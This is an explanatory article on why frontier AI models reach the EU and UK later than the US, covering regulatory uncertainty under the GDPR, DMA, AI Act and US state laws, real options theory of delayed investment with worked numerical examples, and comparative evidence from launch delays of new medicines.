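# Regulatory uncertainty and staggered regional releases of frontier AI

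## How AI releases differ by region, and where the law is unclear

Developers of advanced AI models often release a model or feature in some regions before others, which is called a staggered regional release. In a withheld launch, the developer releases it elsewhere but not in a given region, whether or not it has set a date for launching there. The best-documented cases concern the European Union and the United Kingdom, which have received some frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) weeks or months after the United States, and a few not at all. Companies frequently blame regulatory uncertainty, which means not knowing what rules will exist, what they mean or how authorities will enforce them. Public debate tends to confuse this uncertainty with strict regulation, which is a separate matter.

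A case from late 2026 illustrates how much a single regional gap can leave unexplained. On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that run continuously on their own cloud computers and take on tasks such as watching bills or drafting messages. Individual subscribers to its Pro plan could use them in the US. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK could not, and had no date for access, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). Yet customers on the Business Premium plan had access everywhere, including Europe. OpenAI extended Dots to individual Europeans on 2 December, 64 days after the launch. Even then, only users in the US could buy things through ChatGPT's wallet, according to Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026).

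One possible explanation for the 64-day delay is limited computing capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature used a great deal of computing capacity and that a limited rollout would help the company learn how people used the agents. Those reasons explain restricting Dots to the Pro plan better than they explain treating Pro subscribers differently by region. The exception for businesses may point to a legal reason. Under European data protection rules, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data carries most of the duties. When a firm buys an agent for its staff, that organisation is usually the firm, but when a private person subscribes, it is OpenAI. The reason for the exception could also be commercial, since a company short of capacity might well serve its business customers first.

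The reasons for the staggered release of other agents in the same months are also unclear. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a US launch of the company's personal agent in September, and its *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch in December. According to Constantin's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026), Google released Gemini Spark in more than 160 countries in July but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and gave no reason. Nigeria is not subject to EU law, so EU regulation does not explain its exclusion. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases and was published by the research organisation GovAI, lists regulation, computing limits, missing language support and unready products among the causes of delay.

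### Forms of release, and how far a developer can undo them

A launch date means little unless it is clear how the model was released. Developers release models in four main ways, which differ most in what happens if the developer later decides it released too early.

With a consumer app, people use a website or phone to reach a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can quickly close the service in one country. It cannot recover what it spent on local compliance, translation and marketing, and closing the service does not end its liability for the months when it was open. For example, a data protection authority can still fine a company for how it handled personal data before it withdrew.

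An API is an interface through which other firms' software uses a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw API access too, but doing so harms businesses that have built products on it and may breach some contracts. However, those businesses take on part of the legal responsibility to end users, which may be why a model's API and web app releases sometimes have different dates. GovAI found that when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, software developers in the EU could use it through the API on the same day as those in the US, but the web app reached the EU 71 days later.

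When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the parameters for download, and nobody can undo that. A licence may forbid use in a given region, and law-abiding firms there will obey it, but copies cross borders freely, and the developer cannot disable them or force users to install a later safety fix. A developer unsure how a law will treat its model has most reason to hesitate over this form of release, because it will not be able to act on what it learns afterwards.

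Trusted access is at the cautious end of the range of release methods. The developer releases a model only to organisations it has selected, as happened with GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind in the first five months of 2026. The developer knows every recipient and can end each one's access individually, but it cannot undo what they have already done with the model. For example, a security team that has used the model to find flaws in a piece of software still knows where the flaws are after losing access.

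### The laws that developers cite

Euronews (2026) reported that companies most often cite the EU's Digital Markets Act, AI Act and data protection rules as reasons for late European launches. The three work quite differently.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the current generation of AI, governs any processing of personal data about people in the EU. The UK kept a similar law after leaving. Training a model on web text involves personal data because web text contains many names, and running a chatbot that remembers its users involves personal data too. A company needs a legal basis for each kind of processing. For training, most AI developers rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned, and reasonable authorities can weigh them differently.

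The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and obliges them to open their systems to rivals. The first six, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. For AI, the contentious case is the assistant in a phone's operating system. If the maker's own assistant can read the screen and operate other apps, rivals may be entitled to equivalent access.

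The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only one of the three that EU legislators wrote specifically for AI, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure them against theft. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

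A different part of the Act covers high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. These duties depend on what a system does, however capable its model is. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. For AI inside products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, conformity assessment procedures and Commission guidelines.

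The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so it gave frontier developers less relief than the headlines suggested. It also tightened some rules. The text the Council approved in June bans systems that generate nude images of real people, starting in December 2026, and gives providers only until 2 December 2026 to put in place technical means of marking AI-generated content, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

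In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but some states have. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and describing their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and the law protects employees who raise alarms. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

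*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that nearly all share four elements: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ in scope. The US bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control, and they set high thresholds for a catastrophe, such as 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and its lower computing threshold brings in more models. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

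US export controls let the federal government require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad or reach foreign nationals. These controls can prevent a developer from entering a market, while most of the other laws covered here regulate its conduct within one.

| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Since May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
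| DMA | Since May 2023; first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeat infringements |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
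| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US export controls | Under a statute of 2018 | Civil: $300,000 (rising with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction; criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |

Maximum fines under the European laws rise with a company's revenue, while those under the state laws are fixed. A developer with worldwide revenue of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion under the GDPR, but at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Authorities rarely impose fines near these maximums, but a lawyer deciding whether a launch can go ahead has to consider them. The difference partly explains why equally vague laws might delay a launch in France but not in California.

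### Three things a developer may not know

The most basic uncertainty is whether a rule will exist at all. CSIS traces how state legislators added and removed a duty to hire an outside evaluator. The first version of the RAISE Act included the duty, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 did not include it at first, and legislators added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. A developer planning its budget that summer could not have known whether it would need auditors. Federal politics adds to this uncertainty. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. SB 53 is in force, but it is unclear how long it will remain so.

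The meaning of an existing rule may also be unclear. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) points out that the Commission missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm writes for non-European companies and is mostly critical of the Act, but the missed deadline is a matter of record. The general-purpose duties had a similar problem a year earlier. The code of practice that was to explain them came out on 10 July 2025, little more than three weeks before they applied. At an IAPP conference in Dublin that spring, OpenAI's associate general counsel, Emma Redmond, said the company wanted to understand better how parts of the code would work in practice. Her counterpart at Anthropic, Ronan Davy, was more relaxed, saying that there would be ambiguity, "and that's OK", and that companies should expect to keep revising their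 compliance programmes.

It is also unclear which authority will enforce the law, how soon, against whom and how strictly. Redmond remarked at the same event that she had not seen so many authorities involved in one area. The Omnibus partly addressed this complaint. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the system, except in fields such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance, where national authorities keep their role. What the Office will require of companies is still hard to predict, because it has held its powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026 and has hardly any enforcement record.

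These uncertainties are worth separating because different events resolve them. A vote in a legislature settles whether a rule exists. Guidelines, standards and court judgments settle what it means, usually over several years. Enforcement becomes predictable only after authorities have handled some cases, which requires some developers to have launched. If every developer waits to see how the AI Office treats the others, there will be no cases to learn from.

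On this view, the Omnibus did less than its supporters hoped. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. That seems fair for the high-risk rules. Developers of high-risk systems gained 16 months and, if the standards arrive on schedule, a better idea of what the rules require. But because the EU moved a statutory deadline in the final week before it applied, some of them will now doubt the new one.

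### Unclear rules and strict rules

Strictness is how much a rule demands. Compliance cost is the money, staff and time needed to meet those demands. Uncertainty is how widely the possible demands vary. To use invented numbers, imagine that a regional launch would earn a developer 15 before compliance costs. Under a clear rule, compliance costs 10. Under an unclear rule, it costs either nothing or 20, with equal chances, depending on how a regulator reads one clause. The average cost is 10 in both cases. Under the clear rule, the developer launches at once and earns 5, because it has nothing to learn by waiting. Under the unclear rule, it may wait for the regulator's decision, because a launch has an even chance of losing 5. If the clear rule were stricter and compliance cost 16, the developer would never launch, even though it faced no uncertainty.

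A strict rule can keep a product out of a market permanently, while an unclear one tends to delay it until the rule is clarified. But a delay doesn't prove that the law was unclear, because complying with clear rules also takes time. A company that understands the rules may still need four months to build a consent screen, write documentation and test a model in Polish. The 64 days that Europeans waited for Dots could therefore reflect either legal uncertainty or compliance work.

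Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is demanding but mostly clear. It requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, a duty that California and New York dropped. Audits cost money and give outsiders access that companies would rather withhold. The same duty caused uncertainty in California in the summer of 2025, but in Illinois it is now mainly a burden, because developers know that it exists, whom it binds and when it begins. Some doubt remains over how deeply the auditors will dig, which no statute could remove entirely, but a developer has little to gain by delaying a model's release in Illinois to find out more.

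The AI Act's original rule on AI literacy was vague, but this hardly mattered because a firm could simply buy its staff a training course. From February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had to make sure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a "sufficient" understanding of AI. The Act did not define "sufficient", and its own list of fines did not cover breaches of this duty, although member states could set penalties. The Omnibus has since revised the rule to give the Commission and the member states a larger part in promoting literacy, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

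The distinction between strictness and uncertainty holds in both cases, but vague rules delay a launch when a company could lose a lot by misreading them. The GDPR's legitimate-interests test is at least as vague as the requirement for "sufficient" literacy, and a company that fails it can be fined up to 4% of turnover and ordered to stop processing data altogether. Because heavy penalties make uncertainty matter more, lowering a fine may reduce delays even if the law becomes no clearer.

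### Whether anyone can measure it

In the invented example, the unclear rule had even odds. Real developers have no such number, and the economist Frank Knight thought this difference was crucial. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases in which people can put a probability on each outcome, either by calculation, as with dice, or from long records, as with house fires. An insurer can pool such cases and treat the losses as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, where any probability is a matter of judgment. He believed most important business decisions were of this sort.

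Many later theorists rejected the distinction between known and unknown odds. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if they had a probability for everything, including unique events. Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with bets on coloured balls in an urn, where many people prefer known odds to unknown ones in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. Whether or not this preference is rational, a company's lawyers may well share it. The odds in regulation range from well known to almost unknown. A firm that reports a data breach a week late can look up what others paid for doing so, but the first company to face the AI Office over a frontier model will have almost no precedents to consult.

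To study how uncertainty affects investment, economists need a way to measure it, and the most widely used measure comes from newspapers. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), searched ten leading US papers for articles that contained a word from each of three groups: "economy" or "economic"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation", "legislation" or "White House". They divided each paper's monthly count by its total number of articles, to adjust for how much it published. They then put the papers on a common scale, averaged them and set the long-run mean at 100. To check the automated search, people read about 12,000 articles and judged whether they discussed uncertainty about policy. The index rises around close elections, wars and budget fights. Baker, Bloom and Davis found that when it was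 high, firms invested and hired less in sectors that depend heavily on government, such as defence, health care and finance.

The index is an imprecise measure for AI releases. It captures what journalists write about a whole economy, while a decision to hold back a voice feature from Germany may depend on one regulator's reading of one provision of the GDPR. The word count also cannot distinguish a rule that may never be adopted from an existing rule that is unclear. An article in which a chief executive complains of "regulatory uncertainty" raises the score even if the executive's real objection is to the cost of a clear rule. Newspaper counts of this kind work best for comparing one month with another across many firms. Explaining a particular launch requires looking at the product, the rule and the dates.

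### Who can use access to a market as a lever

The regulatory uncertainty described so far may be partly deliberate, because access to a large market is valuable and three parties are in a position to bargain with that access.

Regulators can set conditions on access or end it. A data protection authority may ban a type of processing. Since August 2026, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Governments also choose what they buy. A report the Commission released in April 2026 recommends that public bodies use procurement to strengthen European suppliers, which King & Spalding read as a warning to foreign ones. Regulators may also find some vagueness useful, because companies that are unsure of the legal limit tend to stay well within it.

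Developers can hold back a product and say why, hoping that disappointed customers will complain to their governments. Apple kept its rebuilt Siri off EU iPhones in 2026 and blamed the DMA (Mayo, 2026, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*). Such a statement may be sincere, but it is also a bargaining tactic. It is hard to tell from the statement alone whether a company wants a rule changed or is unsure what the rule requires.

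The developer's home government can also restrict who uses a model, and neither the developer nor a foreign regulator can override it. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to bar people who were not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. A developer under such a directive may have to turn away European customers even if it wants to serve them and has met every European requirement.

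## Why it can pay to wait: real options theory

When no government forbids a regional launch, the developer chooses the date. Under the ordinary investment rule, a company should invest if the expected profits, discounted to today's value, exceed the cost. This rule covers only two choices, investing now or never, but most companies can also invest later, which is sometimes better than either. Economists call the right to invest later, without any duty to do so, a real option. The name comes from the stock market, where an option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price but does not oblige them to.

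The theory took shape in the 1980s. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) argued that companies weigh the extra returns from committing early against what they can learn by waiting, so an event with unclear consequences can make many companies across an economy cut investment at the same time. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) calculated how far a project's value must exceed its cost before investing is better than waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) was the first book to cover the approach in detail.

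Waiting is worthwhile only when some of the cost is sunk, meaning the company cannot get the money back if it changes its mind. For an AI launch in Europe, the costs of local compliance work and marketing are sunk, but the cost of servers mostly is not, because they can serve users elsewhere.

Waiting also makes sense only if time will resolve the uncertainty. In the working paper behind the 1983 article, Bernanke (1980) distinguished what an investor already knows, what it will find out only after investing, and what it can find out by waiting. Only the last gives a reason to delay. A pending court judgment gives such a reason, but the general vagueness of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" test mostly does not, because no single date will end it. Bernanke concluded that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision.

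Finally, the company must be free to delay, and the opportunity must still exist afterwards. The theory does not assume that investors dislike risk. Bernanke's result holds even for those who enjoy it, because waiting lets them avoid a loss without giving up the chance to invest.

### A launch with a ruling one year away

Suppose a regional launch would cost a developer 10 to prepare, none of it recoverable. The figures are invented and could be in millions of euros. The launch would earn 3 in its first year, after which a regulator will rule on whether the product is lawful. With a probability of 60%, the ruling is favourable and the business is then worth 24. Otherwise the developer must close it and pay a fine of 5. If the developer waits, it spends nothing until the ruling and enters only if the ruling is favourable. It discounts money received a year from now at 10%, but for simplicity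 the first year's profit is not discounted.

| | Launch now | Wait for the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Today | −10 + 3 | 0 |
| In a year, after a favourable ruling (60%) | 24 | 24 − 10 |
| In a year, after an unfavourable ruling (40%) | −5 | 0 |
| Expected value today | 4.27 | 7.64 |

Write I for the entry cost, π for the first-year profit, p for the probability of a favourable ruling, G for the value of the business after one, F for the fine and r for the discount rate. Then:

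Launch now = −I + π + [pG − (1−p)F]/(1+r) = −10 + 3 + (14.4 − 2)/1.1 = 4.27

Wait = p(G − I)/(1+r) = 0.6 × 14/1.1 = 7.64

A developer that followed the ordinary rule would launch, since 4.27 is more than zero. It would give up 3.36, the difference between the two values.

Uncertainty causes the delay. If the developer knew the ruling would be favourable, it would launch now, because launching now would be worth 14.82 and waiting 12.73. If it knew the ruling would be unfavourable, it would never launch. With the other figures unchanged, it would launch now if it thought the chance of a favourable ruling was above about 85%.

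The timing of the ruling matters more than the fine. Without any fine, waiting would still be better by 1.55, because an unfavourable ruling would still waste the entry cost. But if the ruling were three years away and the business earned 3 a year in the meantime, launching at once would be better than waiting by 1.21. A regulator that announces a decision for next spring may therefore cause more delay than one that announces nothing. Users fare worst when a decision always seems to be a year away, because the developer then has a good reason to wait every year.

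### Why only bad news counts

Subtracting the value of launching now from the value of waiting gives the gain from waiting:

I − π + [(1−p)F − pI]/(1+r) = 10 − 3 + (2 − 6)/1.1 = 3.36

G cancels out because a favourable ruling leaves the developer with a business worth 24 whether it launched early or waited. If G were 100, launching now would be worth 45.73 and waiting 49.09, so the gap would still be 3.36. The size of the gain from a favourable ruling does not affect the timing, as long as it is large enough to justify entering at all. Bernanke called this the bad news principle.

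The same terms can be rearranged to show when launching now is better:

π − rI/(1+r) > (1−p)(I + F)/(1+r)

The left side is the cost of delay, which is the profit lost during the year minus what the developer saves by paying the entry cost a year later. The right side is the probability that an immediate launch proves to be a mistake, multiplied by the discounted loss from that mistake. In the example, the cost of delay is 2.09 and the expected loss is 5.45, so the developer waits. Bernanke stated the rule in almost these words.

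Launching now becomes more valuable than waiting once the first-year profit exceeds 6.36 or the entry cost falls below 2.6. At a cost of 2, for example, launching now is worth 12.27 and waiting is worth 12.00. A developer that has already paid for most of its European compliance work with an earlier product has a lower entry cost for later ones, so those should arrive sooner even if the law has become no clearer.

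The principle implies that governments cannot bring a launch forward by praising the future size of their market. Better prospects after a favourable ruling may lead a company to launch eventually when it otherwise never would have. It would launch sooner if it expected to earn more during the period of uncertainty or lose less after an unfavourable ruling.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extended the argument to profits that rise and fall indefinitely, and found that regulation which reduces only very high profits does not change the point at which a company should enter, even though it makes the project worth less. Duties that apply only to very large companies may work this way for a start-up. It would become a "gatekeeper" under the DMA only after great success, so the prospect of these duties should not delay its first launch. The same duties already apply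 to existing gatekeepers, and can make an ordinary launch a mistake for them.

Good news matters again when a company must choose between two versions of a product. Bernanke's main example was an energy-importing country facing a newly formed cartel of foreign exporters. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which pay best if it lasts. Both kinds earn something whether or not the cartel lasts, but investors may build neither until they know more, because neither can be converted into the other. An AI developer may face a similar choice between an assistant that remembers its users and one that does not. Building the one without memory is a costly mistake if the regulator later permits memory, so a large potential profit from memory becomes a reason to wait.

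### How far the value must exceed the cost

In the launch example one ruling settles everything. Demand, prices and computing costs keep changing, and no date ends the uncertainty about them. McDonald and Siegel studied this kind of uncertainty. They assumed that the value of a project follows a random path called geometric Brownian motion, which means that it changes continually by random percentages around an average rate of growth. In the simplest version the entry cost is fixed and the opportunity to invest never expires. The company should then invest as soon as the project's value reaches a threshold:

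V* = βI/(β−1)

V is the present value of all future profits if the company invests now, before it subtracts the entry cost I, and V* is the value of V at which it should stop waiting. The number β is the solution greater than one of this equation:

½σ²β(β−1) + αβ − ρ = 0

Here α is the expected growth rate of V, σ measures how much V fluctuates around that growth in a year, and ρ is the discount rate, which must be greater than α. Because β/(β−1) is always more than one, the company should wait until the project is worth more than it costs. Larger fluctuations reduce β, which raises the threshold.

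In McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper, β is 2 when V has no expected growth and σ² equals the discount rate, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ² and the discount rate are both 0.02, a project that would only break even today is worth nothing under the ordinary rule, but the right to start it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project would cost. McDonald and Siegel considered such parameter values reasonable, noting that σ² for the US stock market was about 0.04.

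The threshold falls quickly when projects lose value over time. With the same discount rate and fluctuations, it drops from 2 times the cost to about 1.2 times if V is expected to fall by 5% a year, and to 1.04 times if V is expected to fall by 25% a year. A company whose project is losing value that fast should follow something close to the ordinary rule.

### Laws that change suddenly

Geometric Brownian motion describes law poorly, because a rule usually stays the same for years and then changes in a day. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compared a model in which tax terms drift continuously, as prices do, with one in which they stay constant until a sudden jump, whose likelihood companies estimate. With jumps, expecting a change reduced the gain from delay, and companies could invest sooner as policy became more uncertain. Hassett and Metcalf's 1994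 working paper stated the result more strongly, finding that uncertainty about prices slows investment while uncertainty about taxes speeds it up.

Sudden change can still cause delay. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a single tax reform whose date companies know but whose new rate they do not. In the model, a company's best response always includes a period without investment before the reform, followed by a burst of investment. In one numerical example, the tax rate is 20% and will rise in six months to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal chances. The company stops investing for all six months. When it learns the new rate, it carries out the projects it has saved up, investing more in each if the rate is 22%. If nobody knows the date of the reform, companies save up projects only when the reform is likely enough to come soon.

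These results are compatible, because the effect of a sudden change depends on whether early investors keep the old terms. In Stokey's model, the new tax rate applies to all profits after the reform, including those from earlier investments, so a company gains nothing by hurrying. If a company can secure today's terms by investing today, as with a tax credit paid on purchase, it has a reason to hurry when it fears losing them. A ruling on whether a chatbot may process personal data is more like Stokey's reform, because it will normally bind services launched before it as well as after. A law that exempts products already on the market should have the opposite effect and produce a rush of launches just before it applies.

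Stokey also showed that delay can occur without any uncertainty. A company that knows when taxes will fall may postpone its projects until then. Similarly, a developer that knows a costly legal duty will end next year may hold back a product this year, even though it understands the law perfectly.

### What weakens the case for waiting

Stokey's companies can wait because each project is open to only one company. If several could take up the same project, they would compete to be first and none would wait. Frontier developers seem closer to this second case, since they sell similar products to the same customers. In the launch example, suppose a rival wins some of the customers during the year of waiting, so that a late entrant's business is worth less than 24 after a favourable ruling. If it is worth less than 17.8, a loss of about a quarter, the developer should launch now. The bad news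 principle also fails here, because early and late entrants no longer end up with the same business.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of research on investment contests between companies, distinguishes rivals whose entry a company expects from rivals who may enter at any moment. Expected entry acts like a higher running cost of waiting and random entry acts like a risk of sudden loss, so both favour investing earlier. According to the survey, neither approach explains why rivals enter when they do, which requires game theory.

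But competition does not always produce a race. Maoz discusses a result by the economist John Leahy, who assumed that any number of identical companies could enter a market at any time. Their entry limits everyone's profits in good times, but by the bad news principle those profits do not affect timing, so each company waits exactly as long as it would if it ignored its rivals. For AI, the pressure to enter early therefore depends on whether early entrants keep their customers. They probably do when an assistant has stored months of a user's history or a business has trained its staff on one system. A programmer who can switch models by changing a line of code is much easier to win back. Rivals that face the same unclear law may also be waiting, which makes waiting safer for each of them. A developer based in the region is more likely to release first, because it has to deal with the local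 law anyway.

Frontier models also become outdated within months, so a developer that waits a year for a ruling may no longer have a current model to launch. McDonald and Siegel covered the possibility that an opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because another innovator brings out something better. This risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If such events happen on average λ times a year, ρ + λ replaces ρ in the equation for β. With no expected growth, a discount rate of 10% and fluctuations of 50% a year, a project's value must reach 2.9 times the entry cost before the company should invest. If events that would make the project worthless happen once a year on average, the threshold falls to 1.4 times the entry cost.

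This argument applies to a single model, but much of the cost of entering a region is shared across models. A consent screen built for one model, for example, will usually work for the next. A developer that doesn't release one model in Europe keeps the option to enter the European market with a later one, and that option loses value much more slowly than the model does. Rapid ageing is therefore a good reason to launch a model promptly in a region where the developer is already established, but a weaker reason to enter a new region.

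Some launches can be reversed. McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting would have no value if a company could always recover its investment. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* says economists have thought the ordinary rule gives the right timing only when investment is fully reversible. But switching off a product does not necessarily reverse its legal consequences. In the launch example, if a developer could avoid the fine of 5 by withdrawing promptly, launching immediately would be as good as waiting if it could recover 42.5% of its entry cost. If it had to pay the fine anyway, it would need to recover 92.5%. A regulator that wants earlier launches without weakening its rules could therefore promise not to fine companies for the period before a ruling, provided they acted in good faith and stopped when told to.

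In other cases the developer learns nothing by waiting, because the information comes only from launching. Bernanke mentioned as an extension that the chance to learn by investing could encourage investment under uncertainty. If the ruling in the example comes only a year after somebody launches, a developer with no rivals should launch at once, since waiting a year would only delay the same 4.27.

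With two developers, each would rather the other went first. Suppose that one developer's launch produces a ruling that settles the law for both, and that the late entrant loses no customers. Going first is worth 4.27, and launching after the ruling is worth 7.64. If neither launches, both face the same choice a year later, and 4.27 a year from now is worth 3.88 today. On these numbers, a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 10% likely to launch. Both may therefore wait for a long time, even though either would launch immediately if it were alone. Fear of losing customers makes waiting less attractive, as does doubt about whether a ruling on one company's product would cover another's.

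A developer can also use a small launch to gather information. Bernanke suggested studying the choice between a flexible technology that costs more and a cheaper one that commits the company. Trusted access resembles the flexible choice. It earns less than a full launch, but the developer learns how people use the model and has less to undo. The developer learns less about consumer law, since a regulator's view of a service for 50 companies is a poor guide to its view of one for millions of private users.

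### Predictions for open weights, APIs and consumer apps

These forms of release differ in how much an unfavourable ruling would cost the developer and how much the developer loses by waiting. The theory therefore predicts that the delay will depend on the form of release, even for the same model under the same unclear law.

| Form of release | Loss if the ruling is unfavourable | Prediction | Evidence against it |
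|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | All preparation costs, and possibly liability for copies that nobody can recall | A long wait affecting all regions, or a licence that excludes one region | Developers publish weights on time but hold back the API of the same model for legal reasons |
| API | Little local spending, and some broken commitments to business customers | A short wait or none | APIs arrive as late as consumer apps |
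| Consumer app | Local compliance and marketing, and possibly fines for the months of operation | A wait until the ruling, then a quick launch | Launches are no more common after rulings than before them |

Nobody can recall open weights, so the right side of the launch condition is large for them, and delaying release in only one region would achieve little. Unclear law in one large market should therefore lead the developer to delay the weights everywhere or to exclude that market in the licence, which takes almost no effort and can be changed when the law becomes clear. But developers also have a strong reason to release early. They usually publish weights so that outside programmers will build on them, and programmers who have built on a rival's model may not return. If developers release open weights promptly despite unclear law, fear of rivals is a likely explanation, but so is a belief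 that authorities will not enforce the law against them.

Real options theory predicts that a developer will release an API before a consumer app, because an API needs little local preparation and the developer would lose less from an unfavourable ruling. The European release of Claude 3 Opus fits this prediction, though one case is not enough to test it. The gap between the two releases should be shorter when the uncertainty is about obligations on the model itself, such as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because those apply however customers access the model.

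The pattern of waiting followed by a burst of launches should be clearest for consumer apps, because they require the most local spending, bring the developer into direct contact with personal data, and can still be launched on a separate date in each region. Among these apps, delays should be longer for a new kind of feature than for an improvement to an existing one, for which the developer has already paid most of the entry cost. Delays should be shorter for features that rivals already offer in the region.

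A burst of launches after a ruling is the best way to tell legal uncertainty from ordinary compliance work. If a developer needs four months to adapt each product, its European launches should follow its US launches by about four months, whatever regulators are doing. If it is waiting for information, the launch date should follow the date of the ruling, and products finished at different times should launch together. Even a fairly strict ruling should lead to some launches, because it ends the reason to wait. Economists have looked for this pattern among investors in power plants. The pattern is harder to find in AI, since developers rarely disclose when a regional version was ready, and they may also have to decide how much to spend on safety before they know who will be liable for harm.

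The theory also predicts that if two markets have equally vague laws and both tie maximum fines to worldwide turnover, as the GDPR does, a developer should wait longer to release in the smaller one. The maximum fine can be as large there as in the bigger market, while first-year profit is smaller. The smaller market's government would therefore gain more from making the law clear.

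## Why launches reach some countries late: evidence from medicines

Small and poor countries wait longer for new medicines, whose launches economists have tracked country by country for decades. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, studied 642 new drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. It found that a quarter of the drugs reached the average high-income country within two years, but the same share took nine years to reach the average low-income country. Economists have mostly tested financial explanations for these delays, and those explanations hold even where everybody understands the law.

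A regulator must authorise a new medicine as safe and effective, and in most rich countries the government must also agree a price before the public health system will pay for it. Since 1995 companies have been able to obtain one authorisation for the whole EU, but they still negotiate prices with each national government. A late launch may therefore reflect a slow regulator, long price negotiations, or a company's decision to apply late. Researchers usually see only the launch date and have to infer the cause.

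### Price controls and launch dates

Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 drugs across 25 countries. The drugs first went on sale between October 1994 and October 1998. The researchers included only drugs that had reached patients outside hospital in the US or the UK, reasoning that a drug that could satisfy either country's regulator could probably satisfy the others. Companies made 1,167 of 2,120 possible launches, or 55%. The US received 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and the UK 64. These were the three countries that did not require companies to agree a price before launch. Portugal received 26 and Japan 13.

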